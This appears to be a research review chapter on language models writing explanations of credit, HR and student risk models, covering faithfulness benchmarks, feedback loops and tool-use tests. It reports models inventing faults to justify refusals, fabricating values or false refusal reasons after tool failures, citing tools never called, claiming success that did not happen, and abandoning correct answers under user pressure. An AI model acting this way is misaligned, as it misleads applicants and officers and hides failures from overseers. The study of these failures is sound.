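Van den Bulck and colleagues found the clearest case in the Saudi HR data. Having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving for every employee in that range. GPT-4o-mini reported the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That is plausible for employees in general, but the predictive model had learnt a different pattern. GPT-4o-mini also described the checking account as the most important feature in German Credit whatever its rank, apparently because of a general assumption that banks look there first.

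Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this mechanism more directly with the SHAP tables whose signs they had all flipped. If the language models had reported the flipped tables as accurately as the real ones, about 4 per cent of the signs in their narratives would have matched the original tables. Between 15 and 31 per cent did, depending on the model. In the student data, the models most often restored the original sign for the number of classes a student had failed. These models date from 2024, and a table with every sign flipped is probably more absurd than a real one. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how often models follow their expectations instead of the table, but it does show that their errors tend towards common sense.

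The name of a feature may be enough to create such an expectation. AlMarri and colleagues had four small language models make predictions on three financial tasks without training examples, and compared the SHAP values of these predictions with those of a LightGBM model trained on the data. On average, the two agreed on the direction of a feature's influence for 55 to 60 per cent of features, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. AlMarri and colleagues suggest that words such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities" shape the language models' explanations of a feature's effect more than the relationships in the data do.

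This is indirect evidence about narratives because the experiment tested language models as predictors, with no SHAP table to report. A model given no data from a task has little chance of matching one trained on it. The comparison is more useful as a warning that around four in ten directions in a narrative could be wrong if the language model wrote it based on its own prior assumptions instead of the table.

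AlMarri and colleagues proposed replacing feature names with neutral labels such as *f1* and *f2*, but did not test this. In a narrative system, code could restore the real names afterwards. Hiding the names would keep expectations about the features out of the language model's narrative, but it would also prevent the model from suggesting why a feature might matter, which is much of the reason for using a language model.

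### Reasons invented to fit the decision

Van den Bulck and colleagues identify a second mechanism, which appears when nothing in the prompt seems to justify the decision. In a third of the student cases, the three most important features all lowered the risk of failing, but the students still had to take remedial classes because the threshold was only 10 per cent. In a faithful narrative, such a student would read that the main features lowered their risk but that it was still above the limit.

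Ministral 14B and Mistral Large instead often described the favourable features as problems. They told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". This is worse than getting the direction of one reason wrong in a list of several, because the student receives an explanation made up largely of faults they don't have.

GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts as well. In Saudi HR narratives, it replaced an employee's details with those most common among accepted employees and based its explanation on them. It wrote that employees who had received job offers from other companies "have had limited external offers", and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

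Every decision in the benchmark was unfavourable, so it cannot fully separate the two mechanisms. The same error could result from an association between little experience and being refused promotion, or from a tendency to present an employee's details as reasons for the refusal. Narratives about favourable decisions would help to tell them apart.

Older results hint that having to justify a refusal lowers sign accuracy. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues measured a sign accuracy of 98.8 per cent on German Credit for a 2024 version of Mistral Large, while the newer version scored 81.0 per cent in the 2026 benchmark. In the earlier experiment, half of the applicants were good risks, and the narrative only had to explain a prediction, not tell a person why the bank had refused them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the earlier figure comes from just 20 applicants and the prompts and extractors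 also differed.

A bank could deal with many of these cases before the language model writes anything. Code can easily detect when the three most important features all lowered the risk. It could then add to the prompt any features that raised the risk, or tell the language model to explain where the threshold lies.

### Errors that fall unequally on groups

A language model that makes the same error for everyone with a certain work history can still mislead women more often than men. In the Saudi HR sample, 53 per cent of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 per cent of the men. If GPT-4o-mini reverses this feature 95 per cent of the time regardless of sex, about half of the women and a quarter of the men will receive the false statement.

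The measured gap was larger. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for the most important feature to 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. By age, the figures were 34 per cent of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 per cent of older employees.

The altered prompts show that GPT-4o-mini was responding to the experience in employees' work records rather than to their stated age. When the prompt presented the same young employees as older, accuracy fell only from 34 to 32 per cent. It was 68 per cent for employees who really were in that older age group.

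Hiding the protected attributes therefore does not solve the problem. The language model still receives the work experience, and it cannot write the narrative without some of these details. In the student data, even when the prompt left out health, Mistral Large's sign accuracy was 92 per cent for students in good health and 83 per cent for those in poor health. All three main features were favourable for 44 per cent of students in poor health, against 25 per cent of those in good health, so students in poor health more often received invented faults.

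Hiding the attributes sometimes increased errors. GPT-4o-mini replaced an employee's details with invented ones in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt disclosed the attributes and in 20 when it did not. Value accuracy for women fell from 95.6 to 84.2 per cent. The cause is unclear, and the effect could depend on the exact prompt.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, either between groups or between versions of the prompt. None involved Claude or GPT-4.1, which made too few faithfulness errors for a gap to appear. The researchers could not explain six of the 19, including one in which changing an applicant's age to 25 raised Mistral Large's rank accuracy. With 100 cases per dataset, the study could also have missed small differences. The pattern is still convincing, because the same few features account for most of the gaps and the researchers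 read the narratives behind them.

They worry that institutions may have to pay for accurate explanations, since accuracy broadly followed price. Claude cost 75 times as much per word of output as Ministral 14B. But a bank can afford Claude. At the prices they list, writing a 250-word letter costs about a quarter of a US cent, and reading the prompt adds a cost of the same order. Data protection is a better reason to choose a small model, because a bank that runs its own model does not have to send applicants' records to another company.

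### What changes when the prompt reveals the group

Differences in coverage and tone have another cause, and using a more faithful model does not remove them. Claude accounted for 17 of the 34 significant differences in coverage that Van den Bulck and colleagues found.

Claude sometimes gave an assurance that gender and race had played no role in a law school rejection. This assurance appeared in 38 per cent of narratives for non-white applicants and 12 per cent of those for white applicants. For Hispanic applicants, the rate was 60 per cent. When the prompt presented the same non-white applicants as white, the rate fell from 38 to 10 per cent, so the stated race caused the difference.

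The assurance is true, and some applicants may welcome it, but it takes up part of the 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 per cent of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28.0 per cent when it didn't. The law school data has only three such features, so the loss is modest, at about 0.4 of a feature per letter. The assurance may matter more, because an applicant who had not suspected discrimination might begin to wonder why the letter mentions it.

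GPT-4o-mini's remarks about health are harder to defend. When the prompt described students in good health as having bad health, the share of its narratives that mentioned health rose from 2 to 44 per cent. Nearly half of its remarks about poor health presented it as affecting the outcome, although the predictive model had not used health.

The effects on tone were smaller. GPT-4.1's narratives for boys had an average score of 0.37 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.44 for girls. Presenting the girls as boys lowered the score of their narratives to 0.36. This drop of 0.08 amounts to replacing one in 25 of the positive or negative words with its opposite. A reader of a single letter would be unlikely to notice. The difference could matter more across thousands of letters, but the study did not test how readers respond.

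Some differences between groups are fair. Women in the law school data more often had above-average grades, and the narratives tended to mention good grades. Claude mentioned grades for 54 per cent of women but 13 per cent of men the prompt presented as women, so the difference came from the records rather than the gender label. Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest that differences that follow from a person's record can be legitimate, while those that follow from the group label alone generally are not.

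Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences that the label had caused. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 with the attributes withheld showed no significant difference between groups in faithfulness, coverage or tone. This combination seems a sensible default for credit letters. Withholding the attributes would often be impractical in medicine, because an explanation of a patient's risk may have to mention age or sex.

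### Sending a narrative back for correction

Because even the better language models make mistakes, He and Martens tested whether automatic feedback can correct them. Their system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* gives different jobs to separate copies of one language model:

- The narrator writes the narrative and revises it.
- The evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values, and code compares them with the SHAP table.
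- An optional faithfulness critic turns the resulting list of errors into instructions for the narrator.
- An optional coherence critic suggests changes that would make the text flow better.

In the basic design, which has no critics, the narrator receives feedback on which feature is wrong and the type of error, but not the correct entry. For the false sentence in application 412, the feedback would be only that savings has a sign error, and the narrator would have to look up the −0.05 in the SHAP table in its original prompt. The faithfulness critic's feedback would be to present savings as a point in the applicant's favour.

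All the experiments started from the same 100 narratives, which an earlier DeepSeek model had written about five datasets. He and Martens chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement, so the gains are probably larger than they would be with good first drafts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the basic design, the evaluator found errors in 30 narratives at the start, 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Sign accuracy rose from 0.958 to 1.000 and rank accuracy from 0.905 to 0.990.

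They repeated the test with four other language models. Stronger models than any of the five have appeared since. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still had reported errors after two revisions.

| Language model | Basic design | With faithfulness critic | With both critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
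| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

The faithfulness critic helped the three models that had trouble working out the correction themselves. Ten of DeepSeek's 14 remaining failures in the basic design occurred because the feedback did not specify what to change. Claude and GPT-5 could usually find the answer in the table, and the critic's instructions sometimes hindered them. In one student narrative, the four features were already in the right order, but the words "most critically" made the last one sound more important than it was. The critic told the narrator to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, so the misleading words stayed.

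The loop can also correct errors that sound plausible. One original narrative presented a lack of family support as harmful to a student's chances, although the SHAP table showed that it had raised them. Such errors were a major problem in the first drafts but largely disappeared during revision with Claude. Apparently, a language model that at first writes what common sense suggests will follow the table once the feedback identifies the error.

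When He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions, most models made nearly all their progress in the first two. Explanation length mattered more than further revisions. After two revisions, GPT-5's rank accuracy was 0.968 with four features but 0.829 with eight in the same design. DeepSeek still reached 0.968 with eight features, and sign accuracy stayed at 0.968 or higher for every model. A bank that wants to cover many features may do better to describe a few groups of them than to insist on an exact order of eight.

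### Why better flow made the order worse

Adding the coherence critic undid most of the improvement. With Claude, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 20 after the first revision and then rose to 28. Rank accuracy ended at 0.860, lower than at the start.

The coherence critic receives the narrative but not the SHAP table, so nothing in its input shows that the factors are ordered by importance. One German Credit narrative discussed the applicant's checking account (positive effect), then other instalment plans (negative), then length of employment (positive). The critic's feedback described this as disjointed and recommended grouping the positive factors. That would read better, but it would make the instalment plans seem less important than the length of employment. In other cases, the critic suggested reversing the direction of a factor's influence to match common sense.

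The experiment's design made the harm worse, because adding the coherence critic meant that the narrator revised every narrative in both rounds, including the 70 that had passed at the start. Without the critic, the system leaves a narrative alone once the evaluator finds no errors. A safer system would run the evaluator last and return to an earlier version if the polished one failed. It could also require phrases such as "the second most important factor", so that sentence order mattered less.

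He and Martens had no reliable measure of coherence, so they judged the gain by reading examples. Some suggestions were clearly useful, such as replacing "However" with "In addition" between two factors that both lowered a student's chances. But when explaining a refused loan, giving the reasons in the right order matters more than smooth transitions.

### When the evaluator also keeps the score

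Replacing the single evaluator with a majority vote among all five language models usually reduced the number of narratives with reported errors. In the basic design, the number fell from 3 to 1 for Claude, from 21 to 7 for Mistral and from 23 to 15 for Llama. For DeepSeek, it rose from 14 to 15 in the basic design and from 5 to 9 with the faithfulness critic. DeepSeek was the best of the five at reading difficult narratives, but the others could outvote it. In the Claude experiments, 18 misreadings remained after the vote, and DeepSeek had read 13 of those cases correctly. Voting also tripled the cost of those experiments, so using one good extractor several times might be better.

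Voting does not solve the more basic problem that the same evaluator guides the revisions and judges whether they have succeeded. This pushes the narrator towards text that the evaluator will accept, whether or not it is accurate.

In He and Martens's example, this pressure helped. The football narrative had used "only slightly" and "minor" for two effects, but it now called ball possession "the second most impactful factor" and shots on goal the third. Both the evaluator and a human reader could get the correct order from this wording.

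In the designs without the coherence critic, the system stops revising a narrative as soon as the evaluator accepts it, so a single misreading can let a false statement pass, and the narrative then counts as a success. Each revision also gives the evaluator another chance to misread. He and Martens left these missed errors out of the study and relied on the earlier test with shuffled tables, where the errors were easier to catch than a single subtle one in a revised narrative.

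The figure of 3 in 100 therefore counts the narratives that the evaluator still flagged. The number with real errors could be lower, because many flags are false alarms. In the experiment with up to nine revisions, 23 of the 27 remaining flags across the five models were misreadings by the evaluator. The number with real errors could also be higher, because nobody checked the narratives that passed.

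Scoring the final texts with an extractor that was not used in the revisions would be an improvement and take little extra work. A person should also read a sample of the accepted narratives, partly because the narrator could invent a reason while correcting a sign, and the evaluator does not check reasons.

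## Tests of dialogue and tool use: wrong calls, ignored results and invented values

Every narrative in those benchmarks started from a correct SHAP table that ordinary code had placed in the prompt. In a conversation, the language model has to fetch the figures itself. It must call the right function with the right arguments, some of which may come from an earlier message. It must then report what the function returned, or say that it returned nothing usable. It must also stand by a correct answer if the user objects. A loan officer who asks "Why is 412 a bad risk?", "What if it were 24 months?" and "Are you sure?" tests most of these abilities.

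### SimXAI's tests of each link

Nguyen and colleagues measured the links separately in SimXAI, where a small language model picks one of eleven functions and then writes the reply.

| Test | Material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right function, single questions | 462 questions from two existing datasets | 86% |
| Right function, short conversations | 26 questions in 10 conversations | 88% |
| Right function, long conversations about a sentiment classifier | 40 questions in 4 conversations | 92.5% |
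| Right function, long conversations about a heart-rate model | 31 questions in 4 conversations | 96% |
| Reply faithful to the function's output, sentiment | number of questions unclear | 93.6% |
| Reply faithful to the function's output, heart rate | number of questions unclear | 91.5% |
| Reply makes sensible use of earlier turns, sentiment | questions that depend on earlier turns | 90.9% |
| Reply makes sensible use of earlier turns, heart rate | questions that depend on earlier turns | 94.7% |

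Nguyen and colleagues made the short conversations by joining related questions and replacing repeated text with words such as "it". GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations. Five members of the research group rated how realistic the invented users were, with an average score of 3.75 out of 5.

Surprisingly, the scores are highest in the longest conversations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the earlier turns help the language model work out what the user wants. The questions may also have been easier. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions for some of the conversations, with the eleven function descriptions in its prompt and instructions to cover them all, so its questions probably match the functions better than real users' questions would.

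The function-selection scores also leave out the arguments, so a call that enters 24 as the applicant's age instead of the loan term still counts as correct. The rate of fully correct calls is therefore probably somewhat lower than the scores in the table.

For the faithfulness test, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the correct function output for each question by hand and judged whether the reply preserved it. They say the test had 71 questions in total, drawn from the same two sets of long conversations, but the reported scores of 93.6 and 91.5 per cent cannot come from sets of 40 and 31 questions. The nearest possible scores are 92.5 and 95 per cent with 40 questions, and 90.3 and 93.5 per cent with 31. Both reported scores fit a set of 47 questions, with 44 and 43 faithful replies.

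If 47 is right, the two scores reflect seven unfaithful replies in total, and a score of 44 out of 47 is compatible with a true rate of about 83 to 98 per cent. The test shows that the small language model usually reports a function's output faithfully, but it includes too few replies to distinguish an error rate of one in ten from one in fifty.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether an LLM judge, a small version of Llama 3.1, could replace the human annotator. The two agreed on faithfulness about 90 per cent of the time, but a judge that approved every reply would have agreed with the human 93.6 per cent of the time on one set and 91.5 per cent on the other. When nearly all replies are faithful, overall agreement is a poor measure of whether a judge can find the unfaithful ones. The share of unfaithful replies it caught would be a better measure, but a meaningful estimate would require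 many more than seven unfaithful replies.

### How errors add up over a conversation

An answer is right only if the language model both calls the right function and reports the output faithfully. For the sentiment conversations, multiplying the two rates gives

$$0.925 \times 0.936 \approx 0.87$$

About 87 per cent of answers would therefore be right at both links if the errors were independent, meaning that a wrong call is no more likely on questions whose results are hard to report. Without that assumption, the share would still lie between 86.1 per cent (100 − 7.5 − 6.4), if the two kinds of error never fell on the same question, and 92.5 per cent, if they overlapped as much as possible. The heart-rate figures give 88 per cent, assuming independence.

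The chance of an error also grows with each question. If each answer has an 87 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.87⁵, or about one half. Some of the errors would be harmless, since two functions sometimes give practically the same answer, but an officer who relies on a whole conversation should not assume it is 87 per cent reliable.

A wrong reply also remains in the conversation, which SimXAI searches when an argument is missing. If the language model wrongly writes that the applicant asked for 36 months, a later call may use 36. The function would then return a correct result for a loan the applicant had not requested. The tests could not detect this, because the language model was given GPT-5.1's script as the conversation so far, which contained none of the language model's own earlier mistakes.

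### Tools that the language model skips or ignores

Larger tests cover tool-using language models in general. Their tools look up information such as share prices, drug information and account balances, so the results cover far more than predictive models, and none of the tests measures SHAP explanations directly. They do show how language models handle tool results under difficult conditions, which are mostly absent from SimXAI's tests.

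*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 language models 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, of which 750 required a tool and 250 did not. In the 750 tasks, the tool returned a value chosen to contradict what the language model had probably learnt in training, so an answer with the learnt value would show that it had not used the tool's result.

The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86 per cent of the tasks that needed one. The most common failure was making no valid call. Two Llama 3.1 models called tools on almost everything, but the other language models skipped the tool in 12 to 29 per cent of these tasks. In a credit system, this would be like answering "Why is 412 a bad risk?" from general knowledge about borrowers.

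One model outside the main ranking, glm-4-9b, never made a valid tool call but still wrote answers that began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible figures. A user would think these figures came from the tool. This is a good reason to have code, rather than the language model, show which tools ran, as in the "source" view that Imrie and colleagues built for their heart-risk interfaces.

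Models ignored results less often overall, but the rate varied by subject. Among the 17 models other than the Llamas, the median rate was 12.24 per cent in finance and 0.68 per cent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that the models had competing values from training for the figures used in the finance tasks, such as share prices and market values.

The finance figure is probably too high. It comes from a rule that counts a result as ignored whenever the expected value is missing from the answer, so a faithful paraphrase can count as a failure. Soni also took a majority vote between this rule and two LLM judges. By that vote, the same 17 models ignored results in 0.7 to 5.5 per cent of tasks across the five subjects. The rule and the judges agreed least often about finance, so the difference between subjects is less certain than it appears from the two medians.

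A language model cannot have memorised the risk score of application 412, so it should be less likely to substitute a remembered value for that score than for a share price. The explanation of the score is at greater risk, because a language model can misreport the sign of a SHAP value that conflicts with what it has learned about borrowers, as happened in the benchmarks of single narratives.

Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which SimXAI's language model is based, ignored tool results in 30 per cent of Soni's tasks. SimXAI's version was trained further in tool use and may do much better. But the material in SimXAI's tests was not designed to contradict what the language model would otherwise have predicted, so the 93.6 per cent result may not hold for a predictive model that has learnt an odd pattern.

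*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found a similar conflict in mathematics. It examined more than 32,000 cases in which language models used tools to solve problems. In 40 to 60 per cent of the cases that ended in a wrong answer, the language model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output at some point, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. These figures cover only failures, and a tool can be wrong too, so they don't show that following the tool is always best. But when the question is what a predictive model computed, the tool's output is the correct answer unless the call was wrong.

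### When the tool returns nothing usable

A service that computes SHAP values can crash, time out or return an empty list. The language model then has to tell the user that it has no explanation, although it could easily write one that sounds right.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 test items that each ask for an exact value from a fictional company system, such as a bank account balance. The language model must call a tool, which always returns something unusable. The main results exclude 336 items that were hard to grade because they asked for something the tool was never meant to provide, leaving 688.

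The main test prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the value the tool returned. An answer counted as dishonest if it presented a value the tool had not supplied, or if it gave a false reason for declining, such as a policy against discussing balances. Of 688 answers, 97 (14.10 per cent) were dishonest, and nearly all of those presented a value the tool had not supplied. The share of dishonest answers depended heavily on how the tool had failed.

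| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout, marked as an error | 0% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

In every row except the first, the tool marked its response as "ok". Gemini reported the failure whenever the tool had flagged it, but often made mistakes when it had to work out for itself that something was missing.

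"Dishonest" answers include convincing inventions, such as telling a customer that their balance is "$4,182.30", and fairly obvious nonsense, such as telling them that it is "#Zx!!". A customer would notice the second, so the share of answers that could deceive somebody is probably below 14 per cent.

The most effective remedy was to make Gemini write a status line, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, before each answer. The instruction listed the kinds of result that should count as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 97 to 6 (0.87 per cent). An appended instruction to check the tool's result, without the status line, left the rate at 6.54 per cent. Sethi and colleagues argue the status line works because it gives the language model something legitimate to write in place of an answer. Code can also read the line and hold back a reply marked FAILED.

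Adding the status line also helped with the standard prompts of three software packages for building tool-using systems, though less. With the prompt from CrewAI, dishonest answers fell from 28.29 to 6.09 per cent. Sethi and colleagues tested three other language models only without the status line, and found broadly the same behaviour. Every tool call in the experiment failed, so the experiment cannot show how often a language model would write FAILED when the tool had worked.

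The first row of the table suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on the language model. A developer who controls `get_local_explanation` can add code to check, before the function returns the SHAP values, that they cover every feature and that they and the base value add up to the prediction. If either check fails, the function should return an error. Sethi and colleagues propose the same principle for tools in general.

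### Visible failures and insistent users

Flagging the error may not be enough if the user insists on an answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks for *Failure-Transparent Agents* in which the language model receives a user's request and a record of a tool that has visibly failed. For example, a program that runs software tests might have crashed, so the language model would have no grounds for answering "the tests pass". In 20 of the tasks, the user only makes the request. In the other 80, the user expects a particular answer, is in a hurry, demands a choice between options, or asks the language model to conceal the failure.

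Six language models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people scored the resulting 3,600 answers. The first, ordinary set asked for accuracy and helpfulness. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose the problem. The third required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Outcome | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Four required fields |
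|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a success that did not happen | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Adds details it could not have known | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Gives a useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The 22.8 per cent is compatible with the zero that Sethi and colleagues found for flagged errors, because the rate depended on how the user asked. Among the first three language models tested, false claims of success were close to zero when the user made a plain request, expected a certain answer or was in a hurry, but rose to 85 per cent when the user demanded a choice between options. Sethi and colleagues' questions were all plain requests.

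This matters for credit and medicine, where decisions are often between two options. A loan officer with a queue of customers might well type, "I know the model is down, just tell me: approve or refuse?" Zhu and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording, because each kind of user had different tasks. But a gap between nearly zero and 85 per cent is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

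The required fields worked for all six models, but the plain request for transparency worked well for only some. With the plain request, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false claims fell from 34.0 to 3.0 per cent, but that of Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 fell only from 26.5 to 20.5 per cent. The scorers could recognise the four-field format, which might have influenced them. Zhu and colleagues also do not report whether two people would have given the same scores.

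Both experiments contain only failures, so a language model that always reported a problem would do very well. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using pairs of tasks. In one version, the language model should do what the user asks. In the other, a single changed detail, such as a contradiction between two records, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. The model scores only if it gets both versions right, which it would do at most a quarter of the time by choosing at random.

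The best of the 17 language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the 263 pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. Most of the pairs concern unclear or risky instructions rather than failed tools, so the scores cannot be used to estimate how often a credit system would invent an explanation. The results do suggest that a builder should test a status line on working tools as well as broken ones.

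### When the user disputes the answer

Suppose the language model correctly tells the applicant that their savings record counted slightly in their favour. The applicant replies, "That can't be right. I have no savings, so it must have counted against me." Neither the predictive model nor the −0.05 has changed, so the language model should explain the result again, but it may instead apologise and agree.

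Researchers call this tendency to adopt the user's view sycophancy. None of the experiments described here measures it with a predictive model's output, so they give no direct evidence of how often a language model would keep to a reported risk or SHAP value after the user objected. The closest test is in *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), where language models used tools to find figures in companies' financial reports and calculate answers from them. The user then objected to the answer and either asked for another attempt or proposed a specific wrong answer. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the eight language models on Finance Agent, one of the paper's two test sets.

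| Language model | No objection | User objects | User objects and proposes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the losses as low to modest compared with earlier research, which is fair for GPT-5.2 but understates Sonnet's loss of over 40 per cent of its accuracy. The spread between models is probably the most useful result for developers, since it shows that the choice of language model matters a great deal here. Stronger versions of most of these models have since appeared.

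Information about the user can also bias an answer when nobody objects. Zhao and colleagues gave the language models invented user profiles with beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. On the same test set, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.52 and Kimi to 0.12, while Opus stayed at 0.66. Their answers usually did not mention that the profile had affected them. A bank's chatbot that stores an officer's past opinions about self-employed borrowers might have a similar problem.

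A predictive model's output could be easier to defend than these answers. Searching a long financial report leaves room for doubt, and a language model that is right 62 per cent of the time has some reason to reconsider when a user objects. When a function returns −0.05, there is no such doubt about what it returned. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers some support for this. When a prompt contained both a user's belief and a contradictory claim from an apparently reliable source, language models agreed with the source more often than with the user. The paper also warns that training language models to be less sycophantic could make them less responsive to everything in the prompt, which would include a tool's results.

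*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available language models from different stages of training. The models largely did not give up a stated answer when the user objected until they had been through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, after which every version did. When the user named an alternative, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as weakly held ones. If this carries over to tool results, the clarity of the −0.05 may do little to stop an assistant from giving it up, since the applicant's objection also names an alternative.

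*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenging language models without offering a new answer caused them to abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. This suggests that systems such as ECHO, which rely on users to send the language model back until they are satisfied, are more likely to make answers worse than better through repeated challenges.

A conversational layer also has to recognise justified objections. If the applicant writes, "I asked for 24 months, not 48," they are disputing an input, and the system should check the record and run the predictive model again. If they dispute the −0.05 itself, there is nothing to recalculate. In both cases, the reply should come from a tool result, and the language model should not generate its own verdict on who is right. Code could enforce this by reinserting the stored SHAP values whenever the user questions them.

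A simple, direct test could be built from existing parts. A researcher could have the language model explain SHAP tables with surprising signs, object to the explanation by appealing to common sense, and run the extraction method on the model's replies before and after the objection. The difference in sign accuracy would measure how much less faithful the explanation became.

### What happens to 0.62 when it becomes a word

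Many people would rather read "fairly likely" than "0.62". If the language model translates the number into words, the reader's idea of the risk depends on which words the model uses for that probability and how the reader interprets them.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) comes closest to testing this for predictive models. It simulates a predictive model's output as a set of samples from a probability distribution. The centre of the samples represents how likely the event is, and their spread represents how uncertain the model is. For a risk of 0.62, the samples might range from 0.60 to 0.64 or from 0.30 to 0.90. Both cases call for the same word for likelihood but different words for uncertainty.

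Nine language models had to choose suitable words to express likelihood and uncertainty. They generally chose similar words for similar inputs, but the words did not match the numbers well, and the models did substantially worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used simulated outputs rather than those of a working predictive model. This should matter little here, because a language model receives only the numbers in either case.

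Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of eleven expressions of likelihood stands for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The language models put the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to assign higher numbers, except to the fixed points "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the language models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37.

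Such a gap could mislead a doctor or a loan officer. If a language model describes a 25 per cent risk as "unlikely" and the reader takes that to mean 18 per cent, the reader will think the patient or the loan is safer than the predictive model estimated, even though the wording looks reasonable.

In a second test, each language model converted a number into a word and then, in a separate query, converted that word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 points and Llama 3 8B by almost 28, which is worse than answering "50" every time (25 points). The small models' errors are relevant because SimXAI also uses a small model.

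This test measures whether a language model is consistent with itself, so a reader's error could be larger. Even an error of 4.5 points matters near a decision threshold. With a limit of 0.45, the bank approves an applicant at 0.43 and refuses one at 0.47, but the language model would probably describe both with the same word.

A language model's prior beliefs may also distort its wording. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues, who found that language models interpret the same expression as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they treat as true. People do this too, but much less. If the effect also occurs when models turn numbers into words, a language model might describe the same risk score of 0.62 differently for an applicant it would predict to default and for one it would not. Nobody appears to have tested this with risk scores.

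Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found large differences between the numbers that people and language models attach to such words. Their experiments concern a language model's uncertainty about its own answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would describe another model's risk estimate.

The easiest protection is to keep the number next to the word. Code could also choose the word from a fixed table, so that a risk of 0.62 gets the same description for every applicant. The language model would then no longer choose the word, but readers would still disagree about what "likely" means. Petridis and colleagues point out that people have always disagreed about this, and that how they read a word also depends on the context and on what they already believe.

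## Controlled experiments: what the explanations do to users' understanding and reliance

An answer can match a tool's output in every detail without making a loan officer any better at deciding which applications to refuse. Researchers therefore have to study users to find out whether talking to a predictive model helps them, and they have used four kinds of measure.

| Measure | What the user does | Example with application 412 |
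|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | rates a system, or chooses between two | Was the answer clear and helpful? |
| Correct answers about the model | looks up a fact | Which feature raised the risk most? |
| Prediction of the model's behaviour | guesses an output before seeing it | Would the risk fall if the balance were above 200 DM? |
| Appropriate reliance | makes a decision with the model's advice | Should the bank refuse this loan? |

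Appropriate reliance is the hardest to score, because following advice is good only when the advice is right. In the usual set-up, a person decides alone, sees the model's advice and then decides again. If the person and the model agree from the start, the case reveals little about reliance. Researchers therefore calculate two scores from the disagreements:

$$\text{AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first decisions that the person corrects after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first decisions followed by right advice}}$$

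$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first decisions that the person keeps despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first decisions followed by wrong advice}}$$

Suppose the officer starts out wrong on four applications that the model gets right, and switches to the model's answer on three. The AI reliance score is then 3/4. If the officer starts out right on two applications that the model gets wrong, and keeps the original decision on one, the self-reliance score is 1/2. Always following the model gives an AI reliance score of 1 and a self-reliance score of 0, and always ignoring it gives the reverse. Scoring high on both requires telling good advice from bad. Low self-reliance is a sign of over-reliance on the model.

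### Ratings and right answers

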